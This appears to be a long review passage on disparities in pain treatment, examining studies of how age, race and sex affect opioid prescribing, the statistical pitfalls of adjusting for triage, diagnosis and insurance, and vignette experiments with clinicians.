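| Age | In the department, 2005–06 | In the department, 2014–15 | To take home, 2005–06 | To take home, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
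| 18–64 | 23.3% | 18.6% | 18.2% | 12.4% |
| 65–74 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| 75–84 | 23.4% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 85 or older | 18.7% | 18.5% | too few visits | too few visits |

In 2005–06, only the oldest group was clearly less likely to be given opioids in the department. That gap had closed by 2014–15 because doctors gave fewer opioids to everyone else. Marra and colleagues conclude that undertreatment has not been an issue for opioids given in the department. Their adjusted figures, which combine all the years, fit that conclusion less well. Among patients aged 65 or older with similar complaints and pain levels, those aged 85 or older had 0.66 times the odds of getting an opioid as those aged 65 to 74. If 20% of the younger group got an opioid, about 14% of the older group did.

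The gap in take-home prescriptions is larger, but the table exaggerates it. The percentages appear to cover all visits for pain, including those that ended in hospital admission, and older people are admitted more often. Marra's figures imply that about 29% of visits by people aged 65 or older in 2005–06 ended in admission. Leaving those visits out raises the older patients' take-home rate from 9.6% to about 14%, still well below the 18.2% for younger adults.

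Doctors have a better reason to be careful with take-home opioids, since nobody may be there to notice if an older patient becomes confused or falls. Even so, patients who went home without an opioid may not have got enough relief from something else.

Landi, Onder and colleagues (2001), in *Pain management in frail, community-living elderly patients*, studied 3,046 people aged 65 or older who received care at home in Italy. Of the 1,341 who had pain every day, 25% got a non-opioid such as acetaminophen, the first level of the World Health Organization's scale for pain treatment. Another 6% got a weaker opioid and 3% a strong one such as morphine, so about two-thirds got no pain drug. Weak kidneys or a risk of falls might rule out some drugs for some patients, but they could hardly rule out every drug for most of them.

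Landi's results are much weaker evidence that age itself was the reason. The odds of getting an analgesic were 0.73 times as high for patients aged 85 or older as for younger patients, which would mean that about 29% of the older group got one, against 36% of the younger group, but this comparison does not adjust for any other differences. Patients with poor cognition also got analgesics less often, even after adjustment, and they may have had more trouble telling anyone about their pain.

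Later studies of care homes have mixed results. In *Pain Management in Nursing Home Residents*, 34% of 288 residents with pain had no analgesic. The number of other drugs a resident took predicted who went without, but age and frailty did not. *A retrospective review of pain management in Tasmanian residential aged care facilities* reports that 91.8% of 477 residents in Australia had a prescription for an analgesic, most often acetaminophen. That study counted drugs on the medication chart, which residents may not have taken, but it shows that doctors can prescribe an analgesic for nearly every resident.

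Studies of emergency care outside the United States also disagree. *Assessment of Acute Pain Management and Associated Factors among Emergency Surgical Patients*, from an Ethiopian hospital, found that patients aged 30 to 60 had about four times the odds of getting pain relief as those over 60, though the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 13.7. *Increased analgesia administration in emergency medicine after implementation of revised guidelines*, from a Dutch emergency department, found no link between age and getting pain relief.

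### How long older adults wait

Moss, Boorjian and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain*, studied 553 adults who came to one American trauma center in 2022 with a broken femur or humerus. In the emergency department, 78% of patients aged 65 or older got pain medicine and 67% got an opioid, compared with 81% and 71% of younger adults. But among patients who got pain medicine, the median wait was 81 minutes for the older group and 44 minutes for the younger group.

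Most of the extra wait seems to have come after a clinician had seen the patient. From that point, older patients waited a median of 46 minutes, compared with 19 for younger patients. The younger patients had more urgent triage ratings, but the older patients still waited 55% longer after adjustment for triage, pain score, means of arrival and treatment in the ambulance.

Moss and colleagues give a confidence interval of 51% to 59% for that figure, which is far too narrow. Their model counts minutes of waiting as independent events, so the interval is calculated as if there were tens of thousands of observations instead of 437 treated patients. A realistic interval would be several times as wide. The age gap is large enough that the wider interval would still rule out no difference, but the 13% longer wait they report for women compared with men may not be.

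Treatment differed more in the ambulance, where crews gave pain medicine to 66% of younger adults and 44% of those aged 65 or older. People aged 85 or older were the least likely to get any. These comparisons are unadjusted, so differences in pain or injuries could explain part of the gap.

Aging gives doctors a clear pharmacological reason to lower the dose, lengthen the time between doses or choose a different drug. It gives them much less reason to withhold all treatment, and almost none to make a patient with a broken leg wait twice as long. Checking which other drugs an older patient takes may require a few minutes, but acetaminophen can usually be ready sooner. None of the studies by Marra, Landi and Moss measured doses, the outcome where a difference by age is easiest to defend.

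### Older women with chest pain

If clinicians undertreat both women and older people, older women might fare worst. Awad, Abushanab and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Age and gender disparities in administration of opioid for cardiac chest pain*, using data from 1,870 patients with heart-related chest pain at a Utah emergency department. The patients probably overlap with those in the earlier Utah study of morphine and chest pain, which was led by Druck, a co-author of this one, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

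Awad and colleagues classed patients over 57 as older. In their study, 34% of older women, 43% of older men, 49% of younger men and 52% of younger women received intravenous morphine. After adjustment, the odds of receiving it were about twice as high for both groups of men as for older women. Younger women's odds were 1.48 times those of older women, but that difference was not statistically significant (interval 0.87 to 2.52). Part of the unadjusted gap between younger and older women was because older women were almost twice as likely to have already had nitroglycerin for the pain.

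Fentanyl did not make up the difference either. About 11% of both older women and older men got it, so at most 45% of older women and 54% of older men got one or both drugs.

The pharmacology of aging cannot explain the gap between older women and older men, whose average ages were 73 and 70. However, the study had no pain scores, so the women may have been in less pain. In Marra's study of national data on emergency patients aged 65 or older, women's odds of getting an opioid in the department were 1.2 times men's, after adjustment for severe pain and type of complaint. Older women may be worse off with heart pain in particular, or at this hospital, but the evidence does not show that they are worse off in general.

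### Children

Doctors calculate most children's doses by weight. A common starting dose of intravenous morphine is 0.1 mg per kilogram, which is 1.5 mg for a toddler who weighs 15 kg and 7 mg for an adult who weighs 70 kg. In a study that compared doses in MME, the toddler would appear to get 79% less, although both got the same dose per kilogram. Newborns need less even per kilogram, because their livers and kidneys are immature.

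Codeine and tramadol are unsuitable for young children at any dose. The same liver enzyme turns codeine into morphine and tramadol into a more potent form, and people inherit versions of it that work at different speeds. Mercadante reports that tramadol does little for about 8% of people because their enzyme is weak. A very active enzyme is more dangerous because it can make too much morphine too quickly. Some children have died this way after ordinary doses of codeine, many of them after having their tonsils out.

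In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that codeine and tramadol should not be used for pain in children under 12. It also ruled out tramadol for anyone under 18 after surgery to remove the tonsils or adenoids, as it had already done for codeine, and warned against both drugs for teenagers who are obese or have certain breathing problems. Doctors can still use ibuprofen, acetaminophen and other opioids such as morphine and fentanyl, so these rules don't explain why a child would get no pain medicine at all.

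Children too young to give a pain score need other scales. From about age four, many can point to a drawing of a face that matches how they feel. For younger children, staff often score the face, legs, activity, crying and response to comfort from 0 to 2 each and add the scores. A frightened child may score high without much pain, and a child in severe pain may lie still and score low. An observer's 6 therefore doesn't measure the same thing as an adult patient's own 6, so adjusting for pain scores does not make the two patients comparable. The same problem affects comparisons that include adults with advanced dementia.

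Older research suggests that emergency departments undertreated children's pain. In 1990, Selbst and Clark compared children and adults with broken legs, burns or sickle cell crises, and found that children got pain medicine about half as often. Brown, Klein and colleagues used NHAMCS data on fractures from 1997 to 2000, and found that children were less likely than adults to get an analgesic, especially an opioid. Dosing by weight cannot explain why a child with a broken leg gets no medicine. But some parents give ibuprofen before leaving home, which may not appear in hospital records, and many childhood fractures are minor. Both studies are too old to show how large the gap is today. Goyal's team also found racial differences in pain treatment among children with appendicitis.

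### When does an age difference count as undertreatment?

A lower dose is undertreatment if the patient is still in pain and could safely take more, but nobody gives it. Older surgical patients who controlled their own morphine took less than younger patients and got as much relief, so their lower doses were not undertreatment. Researchers who compare doses therefore need to know how much pain patients were in afterwards, and for children they also need the dose per kilogram.

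A good reason for giving a patient no pain treatment must apply to that patient and rule out every reasonable option. Kidney disease can rule out ibuprofen and make morphine risky, but does not rule out acetaminophen or a careful dose of fentanyl. Being 88 is not a good enough reason, because some people of that age are frail and others are healthy. A patient who understands the options and declines them is not undertreated, but staff first have to ask about pain in a way the patient can answer.

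By this standard, Landi's patients were very probably undertreated, though mostly for reasons that also affected younger patients. The long waits in Moss's study are the clearest sign that older people in particular got worse care, since doctors eventually gave most of these patients the drugs and so evidently thought they could take them. The gap in take-home opioids is the hardest to judge, because a doctor who sends an unsteady 85-year-old home with acetaminophen instead of an opioid may be neglecting her pain or preventing another fracture.

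## How much of the gap do diagnosis, pain severity and medical history explain?

Two groups can get opioids at different rates because they come to the hospital with different problems. In an invented example, an emergency department sees 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, each with either a fracture or a headache.

| | Patients with fractures | Got an opioid | Patients with headaches | Got an opioid | All patients who got an opioid |
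|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 60% | 500 | 20% | 40% |
| Black | 200 | 56% | 800 | 16% | 24% |

The crude gap in opioid prescribing between white and Black patients is 16 percentage points, but among patients with the same diagnosis it is 4. The other 12 points arise because a larger share of the Black patients have headaches, for which these doctors rarely give anyone opioids. If the Black patients had the same mix of diagnoses as the white patients, 36% of them would have received an opioid.

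Researchers would say that diagnosis "explains" 12 of the 16 points. They often calculate this with the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which labor economists developed to study wage gaps. *Explaining Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Telehealth Use with Different Levels of English Proficiency* describes the method as dividing a gap into a part that comes from measured differences between the groups and an unexplained remainder. The remainder may come from unequal treatment or from anything missing from the data, such as how bad the headaches were.

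When the gap varies by diagnosis, the amount that diagnosis explains depends on how the gaps are averaged. Suppose all patients have either a fracture or a headache. Doctors give opioids to 60% of fracture patients of either race, but to 20% of white headache patients and 10% of Black ones. If headaches make up half of white patients' cases and 80% of Black patients' cases, the crude gap is 20 points. The average gap within diagnoses is 5 points using the white patients' mix of diagnoses and 8 points using the Black patients' mix. Diagnosis therefore explains 15 points with the first mix and 12 with the second, and both answers are correct.

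Recorded factors can also explain a gap without justifying it. *Why are Massachusetts opioid prescribing rates higher in rural versus urban areas?* applies the method to patients with back pain in 2010–2014. In rural areas, 29.5% of them got an opioid, compared with 24.7% in urban areas. Recorded factors explain about 80% of that gap, but the main ones, insurance type and the county's population and economy, are not medical reasons to prescribe an opioid.

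### What changed when one hospital's data included diagnosis

*Provider Bias in prescribing opioid analgesics* (Keister, Stecher and colleagues, 2021) studied 180,829 visits by 63,513 patients to the emergency department of a large American university hospital from 2008 to 2014. Patients got an opioid prescription at 33% of the visits.

The team's first model controlled for the patient's age, sex and marital status, the time of the visit, how crowded the department was, and how many opioid prescriptions the patient had already received there. The second model added 484 common diagnoses. The table shows each group's gap from white patients in percentage points.

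| Group | Without diagnosis | With diagnosis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 lower | 1.8 lower (0.7 to 2.9 lower) |
| Latino | 2.4 higher | 0.0 (0.8 lower to 0.8 higher) |
| Asian | 4.9 lower | 4.0 lower (2.2 to 5.8 lower) |

Controlling for diagnosis nearly halved the gap for Black patients. It also removed the higher rate for Latino patients, who evidently had more of the conditions that doctors treat with opioids. It changed the gap for Asian patients much less, though they made only 1% of the visits.

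The 3.3 points are the gap that remained after the first model adjusted for everything else on its list, including earlier prescriptions. The raw gap between Black and white patients at this hospital may have been larger or smaller, so these figures don't mean that diagnosis explains almost half of it.

Sex made no difference in either model. The model without diagnosis showed an extra gap of 1.1 points for Black women and 2.1 points for Latina women. Adding diagnosis shrank these gaps to 0.7 and 0.4 points, and they were no longer statistically significant.

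The paper's abstract says that doctors were more likely to prescribe opioids to "middle-aged" patients. In the detailed results, these patients got opioids more often than patients aged 70 or older, but not clearly more often than young adults. The comparison group is patients under 20, and none of the decades from 20 to 69 differs significantly from it. The estimate is highest for patients in their forties, at 1.9 points above the under-20s, but its interval includes zero. Patients in their seventies were 6.3 points less likely than the under-20s to get an opioid, those in their eighties 11.9 points less likely, and those aged 90 or older 15.2 points less likely.

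An average level of crowding also lowered patients' chance of getting an opioid by about 3 percentage points compared with an empty department. Keister and colleagues found that crowding affected Black patients no more than others, although it should have widened the racial gap if busy doctors rely more on stereotypes.

Black patients were more likely than white patients to get a non-opioid. This was also true in the national surveys, but not at the California hospital that Jarman and colleagues studied.

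None of the models at Keister's hospital included pain scores, triage levels, income or insurance. A diagnosis of kidney stones doesn't record how much they hurt, so some of the remaining gap could reflect differences in pain. Studies with pain scores give little support to this explanation. When Phan and colleagues adjusted for pain score, diagnosis and several other factors, the gap between young Black and white patients barely changed. At the California hospital, a similar adjustment widened the gap there. Because both teams adjusted for several factors at once, their results don't isolate the effect of the pain score, but they make it unlikely that severity explains much of either gap.

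### How adjustment can hide unequal treatment

Adjusting for a confounder, a factor linked to both group and treatment, makes a comparison fairer. For example, if groups have different mixes of injuries, their treatment can differ even if doctors treat everyone alike. A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects treatment, so adjusting for one removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. Ou, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* that regression studies of racial gaps often mistake mediators for confounders.

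The urgency rating that a triage nurse gives on arrival can reflect both medical need and unequal treatment by race. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients arrive in equal pain, but nurses rate 60 of the white patients and 40 of the Black patients as urgent. Doctors then give opioids to 60% of the urgent patients and 30% of the others, regardless of race, so 48 white and 42 Black patients get an opioid. A statistical model that adjusts for the urgency rating would show no racial gap, although the 6-point difference comes entirely from the nurses' unequal ratings.

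Some evidence suggests that triage works this way to some extent. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) covers 297,355 adult visits to a hospital that sends its sickest patients to a separate high-acuity area. Among patients with any kind of pain, the adjusted odds of going straight there were 0.83 times as high for Black patients, and 0.89 times as high for Hispanic patients, as for white patients. The team found no significant racial gap for fever, low blood pressure or confusion. Nurses sent every patient with a stroke alert or a certain type of heart attack to the high-acuity area because a protocol required it.

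Nurses seem to have underestimated how ill Black patients with pain were, rather than correctly judging them to be less ill. Peitzman and colleagues looked at patients who were in the high-acuity area by the end of their visit. Among those with pain, Black patients had 1.47 times the odds of having started in a less urgent area. The corresponding ratio for Hispanic patients was 1.11 and not significant. The contrast between pain and measurable complaints is less certain than it looks, because far fewer patients had measurable complaints. For low blood pressure, the confidence interval for Black patients runs from 0.70 to 1.41, so it doesn't rule out a gap nearly as large as the one for pain.

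Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, found a similar pattern in 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States. Among patients with abdominal pain, the average triage score, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, was 2.88 for white patients, 2.92 for Black patients and 2.96 for Hispanic patients. Yet physicians then did about 13% more billable work for the Black patients than for the white ones, which is a rough measure of how intensively they investigated and treated each group. Nurses may have underrated the urgency of these patients' conditions. Doctors may also have done more because they knew less about Black and Hispanic patients, who less often had a primary care doctor in the same network. The team compared simple averages and did not adjust for either explanation.

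The bias may be stronger for patients with a substance use disorder, whom doctors may also be reluctant to give opioids. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* reports that Black patients with a substance use disorder had lower odds of getting an urgent triage rating than similar white patients.

But triage probably hides only a little of the overall gap in opioids. A difference of 0.04 on the triage scale is equivalent to moving 4 in every 100 patients down one level. Even if each level changed the chance of an opioid by 20 percentage points, this would produce a gap of less than 1 percentage point.

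A pain score can also reflect earlier bias. Patients who expect a nurse to doubt them may give a lower number, or a higher one. A diagnosis can reflect bias too, because it depends on what the doctor looked for. If a doctor takes one patient's abdominal pain seriously and orders a scan, the scan may reveal a kidney stone. A second patient with the same stone but no scan goes home with a diagnosis of "abdominal pain". A study that compares patients within each diagnosis would not compare these two. Joseph and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians ordered fewer CT scans for Black and Hispanic patients.

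### Earlier prescriptions

At Keister's hospital, each earlier opioid prescription raised a patient's chance of getting another by about 6 percentage points, controlling for diagnosis. Comparing each patient's visits only with one another gave an increase of about 11 points.

Controlling for earlier opioid prescriptions can hide a gap that earlier visits created. Suppose that on a first visit, doctors give opioids to 40% of white patients and 30% of Black patients in the same pain. On the second visit, they give opioids to 50% of patients who got them before and 30% of those who didn't, regardless of race. As a result, 38% of white patients and 36% of Black patients get opioids on the second visit. This 2-point gap comes from the first visit, and it disappears if the model controls for earlier prescriptions.

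But leaving out past opioid prescriptions could create a false gap, since patients who got opioids before may have sickle cell disease or another lasting reason to need them. Researchers should control for past prescriptions if they want to know how today's doctor treats two patients with the same record, but not if they want to know how unequal treatment builds up over time.

Keister and colleagues included earlier prescriptions in every model, so their results can't show whether controlling for them widened or narrowed the racial gap, or by how much. They counted earlier prescriptions but not earlier visits, so a patient who got three opioid prescriptions in four visits has the same history in their models as one who got three in ten. If Black patients came more often, they could have had as many earlier prescriptions as white patients despite being less likely to get one at each visit.

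### People who never reach care

Studies of hospital records leave out people who stayed at home, and this can hide a gap in prescribing. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people have back pain, and half of each group is in severe pain and half in moderate pain. All the white people go to the emergency department. So do the 500 Black people in severe pain, but only 100 of those in moderate pain go, because the rest can't afford the bill. Doctors give an opioid to 50% of white patients and 40% of Black patients in severe pain, and to 20% of white patients and 10% of Black patients in moderate pain. The records would show that 35% of each group got an opioid, even though Black patients were less likely to get one at both levels of pain.

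The department's records would show that 350 of 1,000 white patients and 210 of 600 Black patients got an opioid. Both rates are 35%, even though the doctors gave Black patients opioids less often at each level of pain. Among everyone in the community with back pain, 35% of white people and 21% of Black people got an opioid.

Epidemiologists call this collider stratification. Race and pain both affect who comes in, so looking only at people who came in creates a link between them. In the example, the two groups have the same pain at home, but 83% of the Black patients in the department have severe pain, compared with 50% of the white patients. Adjusting for pain scores would reveal the 10-point gap among these patients, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences or provide information about the people who stayed away.

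Differences in who comes to the emergency department can also exaggerate a gap. If Black and Hispanic patients go there more often for routine care, and so more often arrive with minor pain, they will get fewer opioids overall even when doctors treat equal pain equally.

Jackson and colleagues think researchers can sometimes keep the effects of selection in the measure. If the sample is a population that matters in itself, such as all the patients of one health system, its mix of patients is real and the system may be able to change it. But they also warn that selection can favor the disadvantaged group and mask other sources of disparity, as it does in the example. Their framework allows researchers to keep or remove these effects, provided they decide which population the result should describe.

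### Should a study adjust for income and insurance?

Suppose Black and white patients have the same pain, but 80% of white patients and 50% of Black patients have private insurance. Doctors give opioids to 50% of privately insured patients and 30% of everyone else, regardless of race. As a result, 46% of white patients and 40% of Black patients get opioids. The gap is 6 percentage points without adjusting for insurance and zero after adjusting for it. Both figures are computed correctly, so the choice between them depends on whether insurance is an allowable reason for treating the groups differently.

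The National Academies report *Unequal Treatment* set access to care aside, partly because Congress had asked for a study of differences that access did not explain. Yet the report called separating access from the quality of care "an artificial exercise". Segregated housing, for example, affects where people can get care, and it results from racism as well as from differences in income.

Later researchers mostly dropped access from the list of allowable reasons. Cook, McGuire and Zaslavsky (2012) define a disparity as every difference except those due to clinical need and patients' preferences. By this definition, the 6-point gap in the example is a disparity, even though no doctor considered race. McGuire and colleagues had already taken this approach in their study of outpatient mental health care, counting the effects of income as part of the gap.

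One way to do this is the rank-and-replace method, which *Identifying and reducing disparities in successful addiction treatment completion* used to compare Mexican American and white patients:

1. Fit a model that predicts treatment from need, race, income, insurance and so on.
2. Rank the patients in each group by need, and give each minority patient the need of the white patient at the same rank. The minority patient with the median need, for instance, gets the white median.
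3. Use the model to predict treatment from these new values, leaving income and insurance unchanged, and compare the groups.

Jackson and colleagues pursue a similar goal with a "target study", which selects people so that the groups have the same distribution of allowable factors, without altering anyone's health data, and then compares how the groups are treated. The two methods can give different answers when health and income are correlated. If Black patients are in worse health on average, selecting more of the healthy ones will usually also select more of those with higher incomes, whereas rank-and-replace keeps the whole group's incomes unchanged.

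The argument for treating income as non-allowable is that it has no bearing on whether a drug is medically right. Jackson (2019) argues in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* that a plan to equalize treatment should consider clinical factors but ignore socioeconomic status, because taking it into account would preserve racial gaps in treatment that arise through income. But a doctor may have good reason to choose a cheaper drug for an uninsured patient. Researchers who want to isolate how doctors respond to race also need to hold insurance fixed, whether or not they think it should affect treatment.

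Whether to adjust for medical history is also open to dispute. A clinic can't undo a patient's past lack of care, but it can respond to the illnesses that resulted. Jackson therefore thinks pre-existing conditions may be allowable for one purpose but not another. If a regulator ranked clinics without adjusting for patients' illnesses, clinics that served sicker communities would look worse and might start to avoid complicated patients.

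Even careful studies classify the same factor differently. Ou and colleagues analyzed health spending by about 20,000 American adults in each of 2009 and 2016. They found that differences in health and in income, education and employment contributed more to the racial gaps than the other factors they studied, while insurance mattered particularly for Hispanic people. Part of the gaps remained unexplained. But they treated family poverty as a background factor and adjusted for it before measuring the gaps, whereas McGuire's approach would leave the effects of poverty in the measured gaps.

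Whether a study finds an effect can depend on whether it holds other traits constant. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found that they favored a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied along with ethnicity, but not when those traits were the same.

The dispute over insurance matters less for opioids, because insurance did not explain the prescribing gaps in Thompson's data on doctors' offices or in Phan's data on young emergency patients.

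### Preferences, allergies and requests for drugs

Hospital records seldom show whether a patient wanted an opioid, and they may omit allergies, bad experiences with a drug, or requests for a particular drug. Keister and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate doctors' biases from differences in patients' preferences and in how they describe their pain.

An unrecorded factor could plausibly account for a small gap, but hardly for a large one. Suppose an allergy rules out all opioids, and a third of patients without the allergy get an opioid. To produce Keister's gap of 1.8 points, the allergy would have to be 5 or 6 percentage points more common among Black patients than among white patients. To produce the adjusted gap of about 11 points at the California hospital, where 46% of white patients got an opioid, it would have to be about 24 points more common. The difference would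 have to be even larger for a factor that only made opioids less likely.

Engel-Rebitzer, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preference and Risk Assessment in Opioid Prescribing Disparities*, tested patient preference directly. They used a trial that enrolled emergency patients with kidney stones or back or neck pain at four academic medical centers between 2017 and 2019. Patients said whether they would prefer to go home with an opioid. The analysis covers 1,012 patients, including 455 who were white and 384 who were Black.

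| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred an opioid | 39% | 38% |
| Got an opioid prescription | 33.7% | 12.2% |
| Got one, among those who preferred it | 47.2% | 20.7% |
| Got one, among those who did not | 25.2% | 7.1% |

Black and white patients wanted opioids equally often, so preference can't explain the gap. White patients who did not want an opioid even got one slightly more often than Black patients who wanted one. Comparing only how often treatment matched preference would have missed this, because the rates were similar, at 64% for white patients and 66% for Black patients. When treatment didn't match preference, Black patients mostly went without an opioid they wanted, while many white patients got one they hadn't wanted.

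Medical history doesn't explain much of the gap here either. The trial excluded anyone who had taken opioids in the previous 30 days or had a medical reason to avoid opioids or NSAIDs, which should cover serious allergies. Black and white patients scored similarly on a questionnaire about their risk of misusing opioids, with about 74% of each group at low risk.

The complaint, the pain score and the hospital accounted for part of the gap. After adjustment for the complaint, pain, misuse risk, age, gender and education, Black patients had 0.42 times the odds of white patients of getting an opioid. Adjusting for the hospital as well raised the ratio to 0.59 (interval 0.36 to 0.97). With a white rate of 33.7%, these ratios imply gaps of about 16 and 11 percentage points, compared with 21.5 before adjustment. Among patients who preferred an opioid, the ratio after adjusting for the hospital was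 0.50, but this group was smaller, so the interval was wider (0.25 to 1.00) and the result just missed significance.

Patients may want a drug without asking for it, so their doctors may not know. In the trial, however, doctors got a form stating the patient's preference and risk of misuse for about two-thirds of patients. If doctors had been making false assumptions about Black patients' wishes or risks because they lacked this information, the form should have narrowed the racial gap, but it did not. Some doctors got the form only after prescribing, though Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues think this was rare. Doctors may also decide early in a visit and resist changing their minds.

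Among patients who did not want an opioid, the gap appeared only when doctors had received the form. The team suggests that doctors may have found a low risk score more reassuring when the patient was white. The team had not planned this analysis before the trial, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

The trial enrolled only people who could understand English, so it can't show how language barriers affect what patients ask for or how well they understand their choices. A later analysis by Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues followed 735 of the trial's 1,301 patients for three months. The day after the visit, Black patients rated their satisfaction with their pain treatment at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for white patients. Many patients had dropped out, but the ratings don't suggest that Black patients left without opioids because they were content with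 something else.

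## What happens when clinicians judge identical patients who differ only in race or sex?

Researchers test whether a patient's race or sex changes clinicians' decisions by using vignettes, which are short written patient cases. They give clinicians copies of a case that differ only in race or sex, and compare the answers. Every copy gives the same diagnosis, pain score and history, and every patient has already reached the clinician, so differences in illness or access to care can't explain a gap in the answers. Hospital records don't allow this comparison because they can't show how a doctor would have treated the same patient if only the patient's race or sex had been different.

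This design is the closest human counterpart to a counterfactual audit, in which a language model answers instead of a clinician. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites two of these experiments in describing the human disparity that a model might inherit. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) compares models directly with a human baseline.

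Vignettes are limited because nobody gets treated, so a doctor who gives the wrong answer doesn't have to face a patient still in pain or worry about an overdose. Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for, especially if they see several cases in a row, and those who notice what varies between cases can adjust their answers. In a pilot experiment described in HCPLive's *Physician awareness of demographic influences on pain treatment decisions*, 13 of 20 medical trainees said they had used the patients' sex or race in their ratings.

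### False beliefs about biology

*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known of these experiments. Participants rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true). Eleven of the statements were false, such as that Black people's skin is thicker or that their blood clots faster.

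The first study involved 92 white American adults without medical training. Each rated how much 18 mishaps, such as slamming a hand in a car door, would hurt either a Black person or a white person. About 73% of participants rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. On average, participants gave lower pain ratings for the Black person, but only those who held more of the false beliefs showed this gap.

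The second study involved 222 white medical students and residents. Each read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one about a Black patient and the other about a white patient. Each case stated the patient's race and gave a matching name, such as Darnell or Connor. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they would give for it. Hoffman and colleagues counted any opioid as accurate and anything else, including ibuprofen, as inaccurate, because at least eight of ten experienced physicians said they would prescribe an opioid in each case.

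About half of the trainees rated at least one false statement as at least possibly true. Across all years of training, about a third accepted the statement that Black people have thicker skin. Only about 7% accepted the statement most directly about pain, that Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive.

The table shows the statistical model's estimates for trainees whose belief scores were one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above or below the average.

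| Trainee's false beliefs | Pain rating for the Black patient, compared with the white patient | Accurate treatment for the Black patient, compared with the white patient |
|---|---|---|
| More than average | 0.45 points lower | 15 percentage points less often |
| Fewer than average | 0.48 points higher | 6 percentage points more often (not significant) |

For a trainee with average beliefs, the model's estimated difference in pain ratings is midway between the two rows, which is almost exactly zero. The trainees as a whole did not rate the Black patient's pain significantly lower or treat it significantly less accurately. Even the trainees in the first row did not firmly believe the false statements. Their average answer was about 2.7, a little below "possibly untrue".

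Later accounts often omit these distinctions. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism*, a review, reports that both laypeople and medical trainees believed Black people feel less pain. *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* reports that over half of the trainees held false views about Black patients' pain tolerance. But that figure includes any trainee who accepted at least one of the 11 statements, which included one about hearing and another about catching colds. Trainees with the fewest false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher than the white patient's.

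Trainees with more false beliefs differed from the others mainly by rating the white patient's pain higher, rather than by underrating the Black patient's pain. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the trainees' extra sympathy for their own group. They found no significant effects among the 106 trainees who were not white, though that sample was less than half the size of the white one.

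The evidence for the treatment result is weaker than the evidence for the pain ratings. When the team reanalyzed treatment choices with logistic regression, the link between beliefs and the racial gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). Calling the choice of an opioid "accurate" may also overstate the case, since non-opioids work at least as well for many kinds of acute pain, according to the CDC's 2022 guideline.

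Other experiments by members of the same team do provide evidence of a general assumption that Black people feel less pain. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found this assumption among white and Black Americans, including registered nurses and nursing students, and traced it to perceptions of social status and hardship rather than to race itself.

### Practicing emergency physicians

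*The effect of race/ethnicity and desirable social characteristics on physicians' decisions* (Tamayo-Sarver, Dawson and colleagues, 2003) describes a much larger experiment with fully trained doctors. The researchers mailed three vignettes, including one about migraine and one about back pain, to emergency physicians, and 2,872 took part. In each case, the share of physicians who would prescribe an opioid at discharge differed by less than 2 percentage points among Black, Hispanic and white patients.

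Tamayo-Sarver also led the study of national survey data in which Black patients with migraine or back pain got opioids less often than white patients. The size of the experiment is unlikely to explain why the two results differ. If the team divided the physicians evenly among the three groups, each comparison involved about 1,900 physicians, enough to rule out a gap of more than about 6 or 7 percentage points. In Engel-Rebitzer's trial of real patients, the gap in take-home opioids was about 11 points even after adjustment.

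The experiment also tested whether doctors respond to signs of respectability. Some copies mentioned that the patient had a high-prestige occupation and a regular primary care doctor. These details raised opioid prescribing by 4 percentage points for migraine (interval 0.1 to 8) and 6 points for back pain (3 to 8). The increase fits the idea that doctors need to trust a patient whose pain they can't confirm, but it could explain only a small racial gap. If such details were 20 percentage points more common among white patients, a 6-point effect would produce a gap of about 1 point.

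### Uncertainty and mental load

If doctors rely more on stereotypes when the evidence is unclear, experiments should find wider racial gaps in ambiguous cases. Hirsh, Hollingshead and colleagues tested this with 129 medical residents and fellows in *The interaction of patient race, provider bias, and clinical ambiguity* (2015). Each participant judged 12 virtual patients, shown in short computer-generated videos with a written case. In the clear cases, an X-ray showed a fracture and the patient's face showed severe pain. In the ambiguous cases, the patient had a back injury, there was little to find on examination, and the patient's face showed only mild pain. All patients rated their pain at 7 to 9.

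Race made no significant difference overall, and ambiguity had the opposite of the predicted effect. Participants were more inclined to give opioids to Black patients than to white patients in the ambiguous cases, and more inclined to give them to white patients in the clear cases. In the national data that Singhal's team analyzed, however, Black patients with back pain got fewer opioids than white patients.

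Hirsh and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have paid less attention to relevant evidence when the patient was Black, or that they may have treated Black patients consistently and overtreated some white patients.

They also analyzed each participant separately and concluded that race influenced some of them, but their counts don't support this. Using a lenient threshold (p < 0.10), they counted 10 to 13 participants as influenced by race on each of the four decisions. That threshold would flag about 13 of the 129 participants even if race influenced nobody.

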